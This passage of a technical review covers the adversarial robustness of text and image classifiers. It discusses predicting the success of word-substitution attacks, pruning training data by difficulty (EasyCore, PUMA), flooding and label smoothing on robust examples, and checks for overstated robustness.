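The first two groups use embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, the network that TextFooler uses to filter its rewrites. The skewness and kurtosis features make little sense for topic labels because they treat class numbers as quantities. Swapping the numbers for "sport" and "business" would change both values without changing the data. The skewness and kurtosis features were not among those that mattered most.

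A random forest then predicted the success rate from the 13 features. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the training sets by a series of thresholds, such as whether a set has more than four classes.

### How well the predictions fit

One of the measures of fit that Dang and colleagues report is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(A − Â)² / Σ(A − Ā)²

Here A is the measured success rate for one training set, Â the predicted rate and Ā the average of the measured rates. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. In one test, the forest learned from 80% of the training sets and predicted success rates for the rest, which came from the same nine datasets. In a harder test, it learned from five datasets, with two more for validation, and predicted success rates for the remaining two. The table also gives results for two other predictors in the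 harder test.

| Attacked model | Random forest, same datasets | Random forest, new datasets | Linear regression, new datasets | Gradient boosting, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.871 | 0.394 |
| RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.139 |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 0.864 | 0.348 | 0.450 |
| GPT-2 | 0.890 | 0.794 | −0.013 | 0.523 |
| BART | 0.995 | 0.813 | 0.743 | 0.423 |

For BERT, the forest's root-mean-square error was 5.5 percentage points on familiar datasets and 6.3 on new ones. An R² of 0.904 with an error of 5.5 points implies that the success rates had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so there was plenty of variation to predict. The R² of 0.995 for BART must be a mistake, because the paper also gives an explained variance of 0.960 for the same predictions, and explained variance can never be lower than R².

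The high scores on familiar datasets are weaker evidence than they seem. Each dataset supplied about 56 of the 500 training sets, and random samples of 900 texts from one dataset have similar features. A forest could therefore identify the dataset from its average text length and number of classes, then output the average attack success rate for that dataset. It would score well even if differences between two samples of AG News had no effect on robustness. The fixed test sets add to the problem because, if the 100 test texts for one dataset happen to be easy to attack, the success rate rises for every model trained on it.

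The study covers only 17 distinct classification tasks, counting the merged versions of Banking77 and the tweets separately. With 13 features, a predictor can find patterns among 17 tasks that would not hold for others. The test on new datasets guards against this, and the forest did well there. But some of those datasets may have closely resembled ones it had learned from, because Amazon and Yelp reviews each appear in two versions. Gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, fitted the familiar datasets about as well as the forest for BERT and RoBERTa (0.892 and 0.959) but did badly on new ones, apparently because the patterns it found were specific to the datasets it had seen.

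Predictions also carried over between models to some extent. Dang and colleagues trained a forest on results for three models and tested it on a fourth. The R² was 0.806 when the fourth model was BERT, 0.782 for RoBERTa, 0.740 for DistilRoBERTa and 0.621 for DistilBERT. The last two are smaller models trained to imitate RoBERTa and BERT, so the training data always included results for a model closely related to the one being tested.

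Predicting attack success is much faster than measuring it. In one case, prediction took 153 seconds, almost all of it spent calculating features, compared with 4,808 seconds for fine-tuning a model and running the attacks. These times exclude the 72 hours it took to collect the 500 results used to train the forest.

### The direction of each feature

To find the influential features, Dang and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the forest's predictions became. Measures of class separation and the number of unique tokens mattered most. Two of the separation measures compare the distance between classes with the spread within them. For N texts in K classes, let m be the average of all the embeddings, m_k the average for class k and N_k the number of texts in that class:

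S_B = Σ N_k ‖m_k − m‖²

S_W = Σ ‖x_i − m_k‖², summed over all texts, each compared with its own class average

Fisher's discriminant ratio = S_B / S_W

Calinski-Harabasz index = [S_B / (K − 1)] / [S_W / (N − K)]

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with four negative reviews at 0, 2, 4 and 6 and four positive ones at 4, 6, 8 and 10. The class averages are 3 and 7 and the overall average is 5, so S_B is 8 × 2² = 32. S_W is 20 for each class, or 40 in total. Fisher's ratio is 32/40, or 0.8, and the Calinski-Harabasz index is 32 / (40/6), or 4.8. Higher values of both mean better-separated classes.

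Dang and colleagues report these directions:

| Feature | When the feature rises, attack success |
|---|---|
| Fisher's discriminant ratio | rises |
| Calinski-Harabasz index | falls |
| Number of unique tokens | falls |
| Number of classes | rises, then levels off |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other. If N and K are fixed, the index is Fisher's ratio multiplied by a constant, so both must rise together. The paper's appendix probably prints the index inverted, as S_W divided by S_B. If so, a high value means poorly separated classes, and in both rows better separation is associated with more successful attacks. One of the paper's figures shows the same pattern in two datasets.

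However, if their code used the standard index, the number of classes could explain the opposite directions. With 900 texts, the constant is 898 for two classes and 68 for 14, so the index would be high mainly for tasks with few classes, and attacks also succeeded less often on those tasks.

The effects of separation and the number of classes are hard to tell apart, and the paper's explanations conflict. Dang and colleagues suggest that more classes make a model less robust because the classes overlap more, yet their main finding is that overlap goes with greater robustness. A simpler explanation for the lower robustness is that an attack succeeds if it reaches any wrong label, and a task with 14 classes has 13 of them. The researchers also cite earlier work in which augmentation made the embeddings denser and the classifiers more robust. They call their own result complementary, although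 it is in the opposite direction.

They attribute the effect of unique tokens to diversity, since a model trained on varied texts should generalise better and be harder to attack. But with the number of texts fixed at 900, longer texts also bring in more unique tokens, and a dataset of long reviews differs from one of short tweets in many other ways. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis of a chat model, using only six datasets. More varied wording was associated with more successful attacks when it was in the training prompts and fewer when it was in the responses.

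Dang and colleagues also do not report clean accuracy. How well a model learns from 900 texts probably differs a lot between a two-class and a 14-class task, and a prediction that is barely correct is easy to flip. Some of the features may therefore predict robustness because they predict how well the model learned the task.

### What pruning would change

Dang and colleagues mention pruning only as a future use for their predictor. All their training sets were random samples of the same size, so applying their correlations to pruning by difficulty is an inference.

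Removing texts cannot increase the number of distinct tokens, so pruning should make a model easier to attack, given the correlation. The share of distinct tokens lost would be smaller than the share of texts removed, since common words occur in many texts, and it would depend on the pruning rule. Plain, repetitive praise contains few rare words, so removing the easiest reviews may keep more distinct tokens than removing the same number at random. Part of the paper's definition could also refer to tokens that occur exactly once. Pruning can raise that count, because a token that occurred twice may now occur once.

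Removing easy texts should also bring the classes closer together. In the example above, the easiest reviews are probably the negative one at 0 and the positive one at 10. Without them, the class averages are 4 and 6, S_B falls to 6 and S_W to 16, and Fisher's ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.375. The ratio can also rise if the classes do not overlap. With negative reviews at 0, 2 and 4 and positive ones at 6, 8 and 10, removing the outermost two would raise it from 3.4 to 4, because the spread within each class would shrink faster than the distance between them. Dang and colleagues used embeddings with 512 numbers, and most of the spread within a class probably reflects subject matter and style rather than the label. Pruning would leave most of that spread in place, so the ratio is more likely to fall.

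The correlation implies that less separation should make a model harder to attack, which is the opposite of the prediction from unique tokens. The two effects might cancel out, or one might outweigh the other.

The pruning experiments give little support to either prediction. The hard half of QQP and AFLite's selection from SNLI had both lost easy examples, so their classes were probably less separated, but the models trained on them became easier to attack. A loss of tokens would fit these results better, but Sachdeva's random 17% of SNLI must have lost tokens too, and BAE needed as many queries to attack the model as before. A correlation across datasets may not hold for subsets of one dataset. Researchers could test this by drawing easy, hard and random sets of 900 texts from a single dataset, predicting the attack success rate for each and running the attacks.

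### Whether an example is attackable in general

Pruning by robustness requires a score for each example, and the score is more useful if it holds for other models and other attacks. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, tested both. They define an example's attackability by the smallest change that flips the model's answer:

δ = min G(x, x′), over all rewrites x′ that the attack allows and that change the prediction

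G is the distance the attack uses to limit its rewrites. For TextFooler, this is one minus the cosine similarity of the word vectors and of the sentence vectors. Raina and Gales call a text attackable if δ is below 0.15 and robust if it is above 0.35. Both labels describe a text under attack, whereas Zheng and colleagues calculated their scores during training from perturbed embeddings.

Running an attack at many thresholds for every text is slow, so Raina and Gales trained small networks to recognise attackable texts from the embeddings of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They averaged the networks' outputs to predict which texts would be attackable for ELECTRA, a model they had not used in training. Their data were film-review sentences from SST and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share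 of attackable texts that are flagged.

| Texts to find, under TextFooler | Dataset | Detector | ELECTRA's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable for ELECTRA | Film reviews | 0.461 | 0.244 |
| Attackable for ELECTRA | Tweets | 0.516 | 0.457 |
| Attackable for all four models | Film reviews | 0.281 | 0.103 |
| Attackable for all four models | Tweets | 0.435 | 0.299 |
| Robust for ELECTRA | Film reviews | 0.476 | 0.448 |
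| Robust for ELECTRA | Tweets | 0.220 | 0.099 |

Attackability is thus partly a property of the text and is shared across models, which supports using scores from one model to prune data for another. However, the F1 scores are modest, so many texts would still be put in the wrong group. Even the attacked model's own confidence poorly predicted which texts' predicted labels TextFooler could flip with a small change. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that easy examples and robust examples are not the same.

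The scores did not carry over to another attack. Raina and Gales ranked the texts by the smallest successful change under TextFooler and under BAE. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was between 0.03 and 0.17 for the three models and two datasets. Their detector trained on TextFooler had an F1 of 0.555 at finding film reviews that were attackable under BAE, the same as both confidence measures. Identical results would be expected if each method did best by flagging every text. If about 38% of the texts are attackable, flagging them all gives an F1 of 0.555 without using any information about them.

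For images, by contrast, Raina and Gales (2023) found in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* that different attacks ranked samples in almost the same order. Those attacks search the same set of small pixel changes, while TextFooler takes its candidate words from word vectors and BAE takes them from BERT's predictions. A review may therefore have a damaging replacement among one attack's candidates but not the other's. The text attacks also measure distance differently, which may lower the correlation further.

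Some texts seem to resist several attacks. On film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT on 80.7% of the texts it had classified correctly, PWWS on 78.2%, BAE on 63.9% and a genetic-algorithm attack on 80.6%. At least one of the four succeeded on 96.1%, so 3.9% resisted them all. If the attacks were independent, only about 0.3% would have done so (0.193 × 0.218 × 0.361 × 0.194). Raina and Gales, however, take the 96.1% as a sign that the attacks succeed on different texts. The detector also had some success finding robust film reviews under BAE, with an F1 of 0.250 compared with 0.129 for the average confidence of the other models, though it failed on tweets.

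Pruning with a score based on one attack is risky, because a set of texts chosen for resisting TextFooler may contain many whose predicted labels BAE can easily change. Raina and Gales did not train models on the texts they classified, so their results do not show whether such a set would produce a less robust model. They suggest choosing the most attackable texts for labelling or adversarial training, while Zheng and colleagues, who used ordinary training, got more robust models from texts that were hard to attack. Both could be right, since an attackable text may be useful when its perturbed versions are also in the training data and harmful when they are not.

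## Keeping easy or hard images: evidence from image classifiers

Image researchers have compared easy, hard and random training sets at more pruning rates than text researchers have, and often under stronger attacks. These attacks change pixels instead of words. The attacker may change each pixel value, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), by at most ε. This limit is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

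EasyCore and PUMA seem to be opposite approaches. EasyCore keeps the images that a model learns most easily, while PUMA discards such images. Both reportedly improve the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Average input gradient norm

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, score each training image by how sharply the model's loss responds to changes in its pixels. The input gradient lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes, and its norm is the length of that list treated as a vector. They average this length over training:

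AIGN(x) = (1/N) Σ ‖∇ₓ ℓᵢ(x, y)‖₂

AIGN stands for average input gradient norm, N is the number of epochs and ℓᵢ is the loss in epoch i. Images with a low AIGN count as easy.

A linear approximation shows why such images should be hard to attack. If g is the gradient at x, a small perturbation δ changes the loss to about

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ

The product g · δ cannot exceed ‖g‖ ‖δ‖. With two classes, the answer changes when the probability of the true label falls to one half, where the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The perturbation must therefore have a length of at least about

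‖δ‖ ≥ (0.69 − ℓ(x)) / ‖g‖

If two images both have a loss of 0.10 but their gradient norms are 0.1 and 0.5, the formula gives minimum lengths of 5.9 and 1.2. These are overestimates, because the loss gets steeper as the image approaches the boundary between the classes. For a linear classifier, the true distances would be 2.1 and 0.4, but the first image would still be five times as far from the boundary.

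An image with a lower norm than another can still lie closer to the boundary if the model is more confident about it. In a two-class model the norm equals (1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the true label. An image with p = 0.98 and a slope of 2 has a norm of 0.04 and lies about 1.9 from the boundary. One with p = 0.999 and a slope of 20 has a norm of 0.02 but lies about 0.35 away. Averaging the norm over training should reduce this problem, since the average includes epochs before the model became so confident.

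Ramesh and colleagues support the link with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They sorted the images by AIGN and applied the same attack to all of them. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest training images to the hardest, and the trend was similar for the test images.

### EasyCore compared with random subsets

To apply EasyCore, Ramesh and colleagues train a network on the whole dataset, save it after every epoch, and calculate each image's gradient norm at every save. They then average the norms for each image, keep the chosen share of images with the lowest averages, and train a new network on those. For ImageNet, where some classes are much easier than others, they also keep equal numbers of images from each class.

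They tested standard training and TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The TRADES loss has one term for classifying the original image correctly and another that penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and perturbed versions. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Dataset and share kept | Random, standard training | EasyCore, standard training | Random, TRADES | EasyCore, TRADES |
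|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 58.7 / 44.6 | 58.0 / 46.7 | 50.1 / 23.8 | 48.8 / 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 84.6 / 54.5 | 77.4 / 51.7 | 66.9 / 36.3 | 68.1 / 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 91.4 / 49.8 | 85.0 / 52.1 | 74.8 / 42.5 | 75.7 / 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 93.3 / 49.5 | 89.6 / 56.1 | 78.1 / 46.3 | 79.5 / 48.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 24.0 / 16.5 | 22.6 / 18.9 | 19.8 / 7.0 | 22.2 / 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 55.1 / 29.3 | 53.1 / 34.4 | 34.7 / 14.1 | 39.1 / 19.9 |
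| CIFAR-100, 40% | 69.0 / 25.8 | 65.8 / 33.3 | 43.0 / 19.2 | 46.3 / 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 73.8 / 24.5 | 72.0 / 31.9 | 47.5 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 25.5 |

The attack in both cases was 20 steps of PGD, the gradient-based search that Zheng and colleagues ran on embeddings. It could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for the TRADES models but only 8/2550 for the others, so the two halves of the table are not comparable. The high figures under standard training show resistance to changes of about 0.3% per pixel, a tenth of the usual limit.

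With standard training, EasyCore had lower clean accuracy than the random subset in all eight comparisons but higher accuracy under attack in seven. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 20% of the images, where EasyCore was seven points lower in clean accuracy and three points lower under attack. With TRADES, EasyCore had higher accuracy under attack in all eight comparisons and higher clean accuracy in seven.

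The ImageNet results are mostly similar. On all 1,000 classes with standard training, EasyCore gained 2.6 to 3.4 points under attack when 5% to 40% of the images were kept. On a 100-class version with adversarial training, it gained 3.2 points with 5% of the images kept and 1.9 with 20%, but lost 1.1 with 40%.

The comparison needs the random subsets because training on less data can by itself raise resistance to this weak attack. On CIFAR-100 with standard training, the model trained on a random 20% of the images was more accurate under attack than the one trained on a random 60%. The results tables do not include models trained on all the images, so it is hard to say how much robustness EasyCore adds compared with no pruning.

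PGD can fail against a model whose gradients are near zero, much as TextFooler fails when confidences round to 1. Training on low-gradient images might produce such a model, and Ramesh and colleagues did not check for this with another attack.

EasyCore's lead under adversarial training with TRADES would probably hold under a stronger attack than PGD, because PGD tends to overstate the robustness of models trained on hard images. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) used AutoAttack, which is more reliable than PGD. They ranked images by the share of epochs in which the model classified the perturbed version correctly, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This narrowed the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, while random removal left it about the same. GAIRAT, a training method that gives hard images more weight, scored 7.4 points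 higher than ordinary PGD training under a PGD attack but 15.8 points lower under AutoAttack. No similar check exists for EasyCore's standard-training results.

Dong and colleagues could remove the hardest 40% of images from CIFAR-10, 60% from CIFAR-100 and 50% from Tiny-ImageNet while losing less than one point of accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the same number of images at random quickly lowered robustness. Removing the hard images did lower clean accuracy.

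### PUMA and the images far from the boundary

In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) questioned whether removing hard images still helps when training data are plentiful. They added a million synthetic images to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with TRADES.

PUMA scores each image by its margin, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer of an existing, adversarially trained model. An algorithm called DeepFool searches for this perturbation by taking gradient steps towards the nearest class boundary. Misclassified images get a negative margin. PUMA then removes the images with the largest margins and limits the training attack on each remaining image i to

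εᵢ = −ε if mᵢ ≤ −ε; mᵢ if −ε < mᵢ < ε; ε if mᵢ ≥ ε

where mᵢ is the margin. With ε at 8/255, an image with a margin of 20/255 faces the full attack and one with a margin of 3/255 faces an attack of 3/255. An image with a margin of −5/255 receives a perturbation of 5/255 that lowers the loss instead of raising it.

The adjustment addresses a problem with strong training attacks. If an image of a cat is close to the boundary with dogs, a perturbation of 8/255 may push it across, and the model then trains on what is effectively a dog labelled "cat". Removing easy images raises the proportion of such examples.

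Maroto and Frossard demonstrated this with an artificial task in which one linear classifier learns labels set by another. Without perturbations, removing the easiest points made learning much faster once there were enough data. With a strong training attack, removing only the easiest points was worse than not pruning, but also removing the points with margins below ε restored the benefit.

That remedy did not work on real images, where removing both extremes gave about the same results as random pruning. This was probably because the estimated margins could not separate images that would cross the true boundary from useful but difficult ones. The researchers therefore weakened the attack on these images instead of discarding them. The table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack in the last column.

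| Change to training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% removed | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% removed | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% removed | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Attack adjusted, nothing removed | 89.91% | 58.18% |
| Attack adjusted, 22% with largest margins removed | 90.65% | 58.42% |

In the rows without an adjusted attack, "hardest" and "easiest" refer to how often the model misclassified an image during training. The paper's headline result of 91.37% clean accuracy and 58.53% accuracy under attack came from better margin estimates from a model that had also trained on the synthetic images.

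Adjusting the attack accounts for about two points of the 2.8-point gain in clean accuracy, and pruning accounts for the remaining 0.7. Maroto and Frossard did not combine the adjusted attack with random pruning, so even those 0.7 points may not depend on which images they removed.

The result also has limits. On CIFAR-10, robustness dropped sharply at higher pruning rates. On a harder dataset with 100 classes and 5.3 million images, the adjusted attack raised clean accuracy from 38.28% to 43.69% but lowered accuracy under attack from 14.56% to 13.05%. Removing 10% of the images then cut accuracy under attack to 7.22%. More than 80% of the images in this dataset had margins below 8/255, so the adjustment weakened the attack on most of the training set.

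### Why the results are compatible

EasyCore removes hard images, while PUMA removes easy ones. The table above includes a test of removing easy images while keeping the ordinary training attack. Compared with random pruning, this raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.9 points. The result agrees with EasyCore's premise that easy images support robustness. Gokhale and colleagues' results also agree with it, since their digit classifiers had poor robustness when trained after AFLite had removed the predictable images. PUMA avoids most of the loss because it also changes the training attack.

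The two studies also removed very different shares of their data. Ramesh and colleagues discarded 40% to 95% of CIFAR-10, leaving between 2,500 and 30,000 images. Maroto and Frossard discarded 22% and still had about 800,000 images. With that many left, removing some easy images probably loses little information that the others lack.

The amount of data seems to matter for hard images as well. In the runs with synthetic data, removing hard images gave better robustness than random pruning early in training, but worse by the end, when the model had seen many more images. Dong and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues used much smaller datasets for adversarial training, and removing hard images usually gave better robustness than random pruning.

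The different measures of difficulty explain less. Ramesh and colleagues argue that images with a low gradient norm lie far from the boundary, which is also what a large margin means. When Maroto and Frossard pruned images by how often the model misclassified them, instead of by margin, clean accuracy stayed at 90.7% and accuracy under attack changed by only 0.3 points.

The studies disagree about whether scores from one network work for another. Ramesh and colleagues treat AIGN as a property of the dataset and recommend calculating it once. For PUMA, using margins from a larger network lowered accuracy under attack from 58.53% to 57.37%, although both networks had trained on the same data. PUMA also uses the margins to set the attack strength, so errors in the margins may do more damage than errors in a ranking.

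### Images that serve accuracy or robustness

Another reason the two methods can both work is that clean accuracy and robustness depend on different images. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) kept a running average of the probability that the model assigned to each perturbed image's true label. They called the 30% of images with the lowest averages accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest robustness-crucial.

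These groups cannot overlap, because they come from opposite ends of one ranking. The evidence that they play different roles comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10 that changed the weights of the two terms of the TRADES loss for one group at a time, starting at the 50th epoch of training. Giving more weight to classifying the hard group correctly raised clean accuracy but made robustness decline later in training. The same change for the easy group had little effect.

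Reducing the weight of the robustness term for the hard group raised clean accuracy more and lowered robustness less than reducing it for the easy group. Increasing the weight worked better for the easy group. However, Ge and colleagues varied the weight over different ranges, from 4 to 8 for the hard group and from 1 to 18 for the easy group. The experiment supports the idea that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness differs between the groups, but not the idea that an easy image contributes more than a hard one at equal weight.

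They removed no images, and they recommend training for robustness mainly on the easy images and less on the hard ones. This is close to what PUMA does by weakening the attack on images with small margins. The hard images still helped clean accuracy, so a pruning rule that discards them loses a benefit that reweighting can keep.

### Pruning by loss and by uncertainty

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) pruned images during adversarial training and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack. Training used a fast one-step attack, and the images were removed in the third epoch. On CIFAR-10, removing a random 20% lowered accuracy under attack from 44.59% to 39.63%, and removing a random 60% lowered it to 33.54%. When the 60% was split equally between the images with the lowest and highest losses, accuracy fell further, to 25.32%.

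Kaufmann and colleagues tested removing low-loss and high-loss images separately. Removing low-loss images severely reduced both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, while removing high-loss images mainly reduced clean accuracy. They also report that pruning by loss made a digit classifier more robust than training on all the data, but the averages were 70.11% with pruning and 70.05% without, with standard deviations above seven points.

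Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, used a score that resembles variability in dataset cartography. It measures how much the probability of the true label fluctuates within ten-epoch windows, and images with larger fluctuations are treated as more important. With a quarter of CIFAR-10 removed, pruning by scores from perturbed images gave 52.58% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.58% for random pruning and 54.19% with all the data. With half removed, random pruning did better, at 44.93% compared with 41.04%. This may be the same failure that Swayamdipta and colleagues found with small ambiguous subsets of text.

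The random control at 25% may be too weak, because it may have received much less training than the model it was compared with. Its training was 2.83 times as fast as on the full dataset, but removing a quarter of the data should make training only about 1.33 times as fast. The reversal at 50% also did not occur under a second type of attack, which limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Under that attack, pruning by the score reached 66.93% and random pruning reached 64.21%.

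Nieth and colleagues also found that scores from standard and adversarial training agreed on whether to remove an image in only about two thirds of cases, when chance would give half. Scores from standard training led to lower robustness on CIFAR-10. EasyCore takes its scores from a model with standard training even when the final model uses TRADES, so scores from an adversarially trained model might improve its results.

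### What may not carry over to text

The argument for AIGN assumes that an attacker can take a small step in any direction. A word-substitution attack can move only from one word's embedding to another's, and the change in loss is about

Δℓ ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the two embeddings and g is the gradient for that position. The effect depends on the direction of the available synonyms as well as on the gradient's length.

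A text with a lower gradient norm can be easier to attack. Suppose one text has a gradient of (1, 0) and its only allowed synonym moves the embedding by (0.1, 0.9). The loss rises by about 0.1. Another text has a gradient of (0.4, 0), but its synonym moves the embedding by (0.8, 0.2), so the loss rises by about 0.32. If the new word is far from the old one, the linear approximation may also be wrong, and the gradient at the original word then predicts the loss at its replacement poorly.

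Experiments on text give mixed evidence about how serious this is. Zheng and colleagues' scores from perturbed embeddings carried over to TextFooler, but those scores measure the loss after a search for a damaging perturbation, which captures more than the slope at the starting point. Keeping the examples with the lowest ordinary loss improved robustness only on film reviews. AIGN might behave like either score because it depends on both the model's confidence and the model's sensitivity to the input.

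BERT is also pre-trained, whereas the CIFAR networks learn everything from the images that remain after pruning, over 100 epochs or more. Pruning the labelled examples used to fine-tune BERT can change how the classifier uses its existing features, but probably has less influence on the features themselves.

Fine-tuning is also short, which makes the score harder to estimate. Ramesh and colleagues average the gradient over hundreds of epochs for the CIFAR networks with standard training, which evens out noise and shows which images the model learns late. Two or three epochs of fine-tuning give only two or three values to average, and the first may partly reflect the random starting values of BERT's new output layer. Repeating the fine-tuning with different starting values would give a steadier average, but each repetition requires another full training run.

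## Raising robustness while keeping all the data

No half of SST-2 or QQP gave BERT both its best clean accuracy and its best accuracy under attack. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept every example in the second part of their paper and changed how the model trains on the robust ones. If this raises accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, training on the full dataset does not force a trade-off between the two.

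### Training on the two halves in turn

When BERT trained on the robust half alone, its training loss fell almost to zero while its test loss rose, the usual sign of overfitting. But its accuracy under TextFooler attacks kept rising even after the training loss was near zero. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model first fits these examples through simple patterns and starts to learn their robust features only later.

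Once the model classifies an example correctly with high confidence, that example has little influence on training. With two labels, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each of the model's raw scores has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. The gradient for a review with p = 0.999 is therefore a hundredth the size of the gradient for one with p = 0.9. In a mixed dataset, plain reviews would reach high confidence early, and the other reviews would have most of the influence on the rest of training.

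To test this, the researchers split SST-2 into a robust half and a non-robust half and trained one model on both, switching every two epochs. Even when the non-robust half came first, the next two epochs on the robust half raised accuracy under attack. The benefit shrank in later rounds as the loss on the robust half approached zero. Learning from one half also conflicted with learning from the other, which the researchers take as a sign that the model learns different features from each.

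The experiment was not repeated with two random halves. A network usually forgets part of one set of examples while it trains on another, so some of the conflict may be unrelated to robustness. As the training loss approaches zero, the model's confidences approach 1, which may have weakened TextFooler's search. This is another possible explanation for the late rise in accuracy under attack.

### Flooding and label smoothing

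The proposed remedy keeps the ordinary loss ℓ for most examples and changes it for the most robust 30% of SST-2 and the most robust half of QQP and AG News. Zheng and colleagues tried two changes. Flooding stops the loss from falling below a chosen level b:

flooded loss = |ℓ − b| + b

They set b to 0.2. For a review with a loss of 0.5, the flooded loss is also 0.5, and training lowers it as usual. For a review with a loss of 0.05, the flooded loss is |0.05 − 0.2| + 0.2, or 0.35. Training can reduce this only by raising the ordinary loss towards 0.2, where the model gives the true label a probability of 0.82.

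Label smoothing changes the target instead. The usual target y is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. With C labels, the smoothed target is

y_smooth = (1 − α) y + α/C

Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.8, far above the common value of about 0.1. For a positive review, the targets become 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative". The loss is 0.67 if the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, but 1.85 if it gives 0.99. On AG News, which has four topics, the target is 0.4 for the correct topic and 0.2 for each of the others.

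They compared both methods with PGD training and with FreeLB, which uses the computation in PGD more fully. PGD training uses only the perturbation from the last step. FreeLB also records how the model's parameters θ should change at each of the K steps and updates them with the average:

g = (1/K) Σ ∇_θ L(f(X + δₜ), y)

Each step already requires a pass through the network, so these extra gradients add little computation. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler for BERT-base.

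| Training method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under attack | QQP, clean | QQP, under attack | AG News, clean | AG News, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% | 94.7% | 14.7% |
| PGD | 92.2% | 18.1% | 91.2% | 33.6% | 95.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB | 91.7% | 29.4% | 91.3% | 36.4% | 95.0% | 33.2% |
| Flooding on robust examples | 92.3% | 46.8% | 90.9% | 39.4% | 94.5% | 76.6% |
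| Label smoothing on robust examples | 91.9% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 44.5% | 94.7% | 79.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points compared with ordinary training, and it rose on QQP. Both methods also beat FreeLB under BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with spelling changes. On SST-2, for example, flooding raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 3.8% to 42.4%, while FreeLB reached 23.9%.

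The FreeLB results are less certain than they appear in the table, because another table in the same paper lists 27.4% under attack on QQP instead of 36.4%. Label smoothing therefore leads FreeLB on that dataset by either 8 or 17 points.

A further experiment tests whether it matters which examples the methods treat differently. Zheng and colleagues applied flooding or label smoothing to the robust, swing or non-robust half and used the ordinary loss for the rest. All the models saw the full dataset, and their clean accuracies differed by less than a point within each dataset. These are their accuracies under TextFooler:

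| Half with the changed loss | SST-2, flooding | SST-2, label smoothing | QQP, flooding | QQP, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 46.0% | 41.4% | 39.4% | 44.5% |
| Swing | 14.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Non-robust | 11.9% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 24.2% |

Changing the loss on the robust half helped most in every column. On SST-2, applying label smoothing to the non-robust half left accuracy under attack close to the 6.1% from ordinary training. Extending either method to more of the dataset raised accuracy under attack at first, then lowered it.

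Independent results also suggest that flooding the whole dataset is not enough. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested Flooding-X, an earlier defence that restricts the loss without singling out robust examples. Under TextFooler attacks on SST-2, its accuracy was 4.12%, compared with 6.32% for ordinary fine-tuning. It was also slightly worse on three of their five other datasets.

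The method keeps all the data but takes more computation. Finding the robust examples took roughly 90 passes through the dataset, and the final training then took another five. FreeLB with five steps would need about 25 passes to train for five epochs.

### Whether the attack or the model has changed

The main objection is that flooding and label smoothing change the confidences that guide TextFooler's search, so some of the robustness gain may come from a weaker search.

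The temperature adjustment that Raina and colleagues used can serve as a check. It fits the temperature to a validation set:

T* = argmin_T Σ −log P(true label | x; T)

Any rewrite that fools the adjusted model also fools the original, because the temperature never changes which label has the highest score.

Several gains proved false under this check. Some training methods, including DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training developed for images, rescale every gradient to the same length. Raina and colleagues found that this rescaling alone makes a model extremely confident. DeBERTa's average confidence on film-review sentences rose from 97.08% to 99.96%. The table shows how these models performed under TextFooler before and after the adjustment.

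| DeBERTa's training | Under attack, standard test | Under attack, adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| PGD | 19.92% | 19.90% |
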